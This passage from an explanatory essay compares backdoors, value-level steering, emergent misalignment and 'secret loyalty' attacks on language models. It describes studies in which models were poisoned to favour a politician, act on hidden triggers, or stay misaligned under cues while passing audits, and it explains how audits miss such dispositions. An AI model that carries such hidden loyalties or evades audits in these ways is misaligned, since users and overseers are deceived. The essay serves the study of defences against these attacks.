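The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, matched the original model's.

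This fits Li's finding that harmful answers become rarer as prompts get farther from the training data. It also weakens an early control experiment, in which Betley's team found little broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for a security course. Dubiński's team, which includes Betley, found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

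A developer who has the training data can easily run this test by rewriting standard questions in the data's format or on its subject. Someone who downloads a finished model has to guess the cue.

### What the tester has to know in advance

Each of these tests depends on knowledge that a real auditor may lack.

| Test | Does the tester have to choose the trait? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
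| Toxic persona feature | Yes, to find the feature | Activations, and the model from before fine-tuning |
| Activation distance | No | Activations, and a model trained on clean data |
| Persona vectors | Yes | Activations, the training data, and the model before training |
| Direct questions | Partly, through the choice of questions | A clean model, to estimate false alarms |
| Questions like the training data | Yes, for the judge to score | Some knowledge of the training data |

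A test for a chosen trait only detects shifts that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI could compare its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with earlier versions, but none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the comparison didn't help.

Comparing two models avoids this difficulty but creates others. Suppose the shop compares its assistant before and after fine-tuning on the commission-era chats. The favouritism will be one change among many, alongside differences in tone, length and knowledge of ovens, and somebody still has to decide which changes are unwelcome. The method also depends on the earlier model being free of the bias. If the general-purpose model already favoured the supplier when the shop obtained it, both versions would do so, and the comparison would not reveal the favouritism.

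### Undoing the shift with good examples

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140 and its summary table lists 200. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5 per cent.

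Backdoors seem to last longer. Souly's language-switching backdoor faded only slowly under further training on clean data, and the backdoored models in Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 paper on "sleeper agents" kept their planted behaviour through safety training. This is probably for the same reason that the doses differ: ordinary good answers counteract a general tendency but hardly affect a backdoor. But nobody in these studies planted both kinds of change in the same model and retrained it on the same data, so the difference in durability is only a rough impression.

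OpenAI's reversal is also narrower than a score of 0.1 per cent suggests. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The team warns that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. The team also didn't try to remove a mild preference like the ones Draganov planted, which ordinary good answers might not contradict.

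Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a reversed model can still misbehave. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and afterwards on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Even after 10,000 examples, models that looked aligned on the standard questions could give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Such retraining may therefore hide the problem from an ordinary audit without fully removing it. It does lower the overall rate of misbehaviour, so it may still be worth doing.

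Answer length may also partly explain some quick reversals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, 40 safe examples seemed to correct a misaligned model, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao's team made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. The same could be true of OpenAI's result if its secure code differed noticeably in length from the insecure code.

Anthropic tried intervening on the persona vector instead of retraining. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations reversed the unwanted change but made the model less capable in general. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Because the vector already supplied the bad trait, training strengthened it less. Once the researchers removed the vector, the models largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on a standard knowledge test. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, in which subtracting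 a similar direction during training made misalignment worse.

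## Are the two kinds of attack really distinct?

The two kinds of attack are only partly distinct. By the working definition, a backdoor needs a trigger, whereas value-level steering doesn't. But some attacks use a trigger to activate a changed disposition, and some models develop triggers that nobody planted. Most of the differences are matters of degree. The clearest exception is intent, which is hard to infer from the data or the model.

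### The case for one category

Poisoning researchers already treat deliberate changes to a model's attitudes as part of their subject. Draganov and colleagues list sentiment steering among the usual objectives of poisoning attacks, alongside misalignment and the removal of refusals. Instilling false beliefs seems to be another such objective, since most people would readily describe the votes for fake news in Hillel's experiment as poisoning.

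In the June 2026 policy paper *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne group ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties as "model subversion" and name poisoned training data as the main route to all three. Tom Davidson takes a similar view in Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). One of the three poisoning attacks that worry him most makes a model pursue a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password.

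Banerjee and Aarne also argue that the two attacks may use the same method. They suggest that the poisoning technique that gives today's models a simple bias could make a more capable model scheme for the attacker. No experiment supports this forecast yet. But if the method is the same, many of the same defences apply, such as access controls and records of where data came from.

They also count dishonest user feedback as poisoning, though only in a footnote. In the main text, they treat poisoning after pretraining as something insiders would do, because most of that data is private. In the footnote, they make an exception for systems that learn from their users. Attackers could prompt such a system for answers that promote an ideology and give them a thumbs-up, gradually shifting the model without breaking into anything.

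Banerjee and Aarne offer no experiment, incident or citation for the feedback route. For backdoors planted through public data, they cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that text let users bypass the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1. The closest thing to a demonstration of the feedback route is Hillel's laboratory study, which implanted false claims and insecure code, not an ideology.

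### The case for two

A shift in values can happen without an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have met that standard because OpenAI made every change. Signed copies of the model and strict access controls would not have prevented the shift. Dubiński and colleagues also distinguish bad examples that enter training by accident from those that enter through poisoning.

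The shop could end up with the same assistant whether a supplier's agent or the old sales commission had slanted its chats. So although intent matters for assigning blame, it is a poor basis for deciding what to test for.

The two kinds of attack differ in practice in what they teach the model, how much poisoned data they need, and how easily they can be detected and corrected. One insult after a code word exposes a backdoor, but one recommendation of an oven doesn't prove favouritism, which shows only when someone compares many conversations. A broad slant also tends to need a larger share of the training data than a backdoor does, and good examples counteract it more easily.

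Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. This is reasonable for politics, where evaluators know what to ask, but less reassuring for flattery, which OpenAI's release tests didn't track, or for a preference between oven suppliers. They also concede that bias is hard to remove once found. Developers can rarely trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens, later training may suppress only its obvious signs, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

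### Dispositions that appear only in some contexts

Draganov's conditional models, which favoured Catholicism when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan, are a deliberate hybrid of the two attacks. As in value-level steering, the payload was a preference and the training examples looked harmless, but the preference depended on a cue, as in a backdoor. The cue was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also worked to some extent, while robotics and jazz had less effect. The reverse pairing, in which Catholic cues were meant to trigger a preference for Reagan, worked much worse, so an attacker can't link just any two topics.

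The misalignment in Dubiński's models came to depend on cues from their bad training data, though no one had planted a trigger. More bad data didn't always make the misalignment easier to see. On a question that offered the model a wish, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose past a certain point.

The same thing happened with inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the developer adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example that cheating on a coding test is allowed. The behaviour then implies less about the model's character. In Dubiński's experiments with insecure code, obvious lies and data that evoke a Hitler persona, this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions. But the models still gave misaligned answers when a prompt included the statement or harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with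 the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, weakened this effect but did not remove it.

These triggers probably arise in much the same way as a planted backdoor, because the harmless examples in Dubiński's mixtures confine the malicious behavior to prompts that resemble the harmful examples. Whether narrow bad data changes a model's behavior broadly or only under certain conditions therefore depends partly on the rest of the training set, and finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

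### Unfair payloads and emotional triggers

Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, built a backdoor for models that process both images and text. When the trigger is present, the model answers wrongly for people in one demographic group and correctly for everyone else. They measure unfairness as the gap in accuracy between the groups.

Without the trigger, the models stayed above 95 per cent accuracy with a gap below 1.5 points, and they would have passed a routine fairness check. Many backdoors fade as a model trains on new tasks, but on a set of skin-lesion images this one still produced a bias above 27 per cent after two further rounds of training, while earlier fairness backdoors had dropped to single digits. Spectral signatures, the outlier test, weakened it but didn't remove it. Replaying old examples during later training, a common way to stop a model from forgetting, made the bias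 stronger.

Luo and Shu's model treats both groups about equally until the trigger appears, and only then looks prejudiced. It is a classic backdoor with a socially harmful payload. It is also only partly a data attack, because the attacker trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download. Cho's hidden stereotypes, which needed no trigger, are much closer to a changed disposition.

Liu and colleagues combined a conventional payload with a diffuse trigger. Their backdoors respond to an emotional style, such as hostility or humility, which people can express in many ways, and make the model give one response that the attacker chose. Poisoning 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, or 364 examples in the instruction-following task, was enough for a success rate above 98 per cent on the main models. When the team rewrote emotional prompts in neutral language, the models' activations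 moved back towards those for ordinary text.

The backdoor survived further training on clean data. One defence did help. As the model writes, it compares the model's word probabilities with those of a clean model trained for the same task. A monitor for memorised output, such as ConfGuard, might also work, since the response is fixed. In the shop, any angry customer could set off such a backdoor by accident, so staff might discover it sooner than one tied to a code word.

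### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model covertly serves one actor, called the principal, which might be a state, a company or an executive. Joe Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), argue that secret loyalties are a distinct threat. Unlike emergent misalignment, a secret loyalty benefits a particular actor, which gives defenders something to look for.

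The summary of *A research agenda for secret loyalties* places models with secret loyalties on two scales. Breadth of activation runs from responding only to a single password to constantly looking for opportunities to act. Breadth of action runs from producing one fixed output to doing whatever the model judges useful to its principal. A standard backdoor is narrow on both scales. The shop's assistant has broad activation, because it favours the supplier whenever it gives advice, but its range of actions is fairly narrow.

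The summary's definition requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, while the paper's abstract doesn't mention intent. The difference matters for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. If xAI is right, a deployed product favoured one person without an attacker causing it.

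In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately built Qwen models that encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician and otherwise behaved normally. At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to bring it out. One variant also acted for other politicians in up to 19 per cent of tests, mostly those similar to the intended one, so a loyalty to one person can broaden into a wider political sympathy.

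The loyalty resembled value-level steering in needing a lot of training data. It took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same setup. But as with a backdoor, the share of poisoned data seemed to matter little. When the team cut it from 12.5 to 3.125 per cent while keeping the number of poisoned examples that the model processed roughly constant, the success rate fell from 61.5 to 55.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Ordinary chat probably contains almost nothing that contradicts such a narrow loyalty, whereas it does counteract a general slant.

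Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never exposed the models' loyalty with any of five kinds of question, even when they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the name, direct questions exposed it at most 17 per cent of the time.

A judge model did better on the training data, which was openly harmful. It read 100 random conversations from each mixture. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying were poisoned, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, the other two flagged at 3.125 per cent were ordinary chats, so the judge would probably flag conversations in a clean dataset too, and somebody would have to read them.

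*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an online essay, argues that the two attacks differ in kind. A backdoor's designer chooses both the trigger and the response, whereas the designer of a secret loyalty chooses only a goal and leaves the model to work out when and how to serve it. Defenders should therefore look for signs that a model gives one actor special status, for reasoning about opportunities it decided not to take, and for attempts to influence the training of its successors.

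This is a good reason to expect a different problem from more capable models, but it doesn't describe the models researchers have built so far. Lamerton and Roger's models perform a learned behaviour under a learned condition. A comment under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same point, that subtly favouring an entity is far from reasoning strategically on its behalf. If planning is what makes an attack different in kind, today's steered models belong in the same category as classic backdoors.

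| Case | What it shares with a backdoor | What it shares with value-level steering |
|---|---|---|
| Draganov and colleagues, conditional preference | A planted cue switches it on | The payload is a preference; the examples look harmless and make up half the data |
| Dubiński and colleagues, conditional misalignment | It appears only with certain cues and passes ordinary tests | The malice is broad, and nobody has to intend it |
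| Luo and Shu, fairness backdoor | A planted trigger, chosen errors and normal accuracy without the trigger | The harm is a bias against a group |
| Liu and colleagues, emotional trigger | A small dose and a fixed response | The influence lies in a general style, with no odd word to find |
| Lamerton and Roger, narrow loyalty | A narrow condition and openly harmful examples | The model favours one side in varied wording, after many examples |

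### Degree, kind and what to look for

These cases differ by degree in how broad the trigger and payload are, how much of the training data is poisoned, and what that data looks like. Detectors can still fail completely at the extremes. Trigger searches fail when every answer is slanted, and outlier tests fail when no clean examples remain.

Intent is a difference in kind, since somebody either meant to change the model or didn't. A company that knows whether the change was deliberate can decide whether to search for an intruder, but it still won't know which behaviour to test.

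| How the defender classifies the problem | What they look for | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is poisoning | Tampering, suspicious sources and unauthorised access | Shifts from authorised data or sincere ratings |
| Backdoors and value shifts are separate | Triggers for one, tendencies on ordinary questions for the other | Dispositions that depend on context |
| Secret loyalty | Who benefits, and unequal treatment of comparable actors | Flattery or malice that serves nobody in particular |
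| Positions on the scales of activation and action | Each suspected trait, tested in many contexts | Traits that nobody thought to list |

Using the two scales seems most sensible, but it takes many conversations. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every plausible principal under every plausible condition, and they used 20 audit conversations for each combination. With 50 principals and 40 conditions, that would take 40,000 conversations, not counting any comparison with a clean model.

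The shop has an easier job, because it sells a limited number of brands and can check whether the assistant recommends each one about as often as its merits justify. It should also write some test questions in the style of the commission-era chats, to catch any favouritism that plain questions miss.
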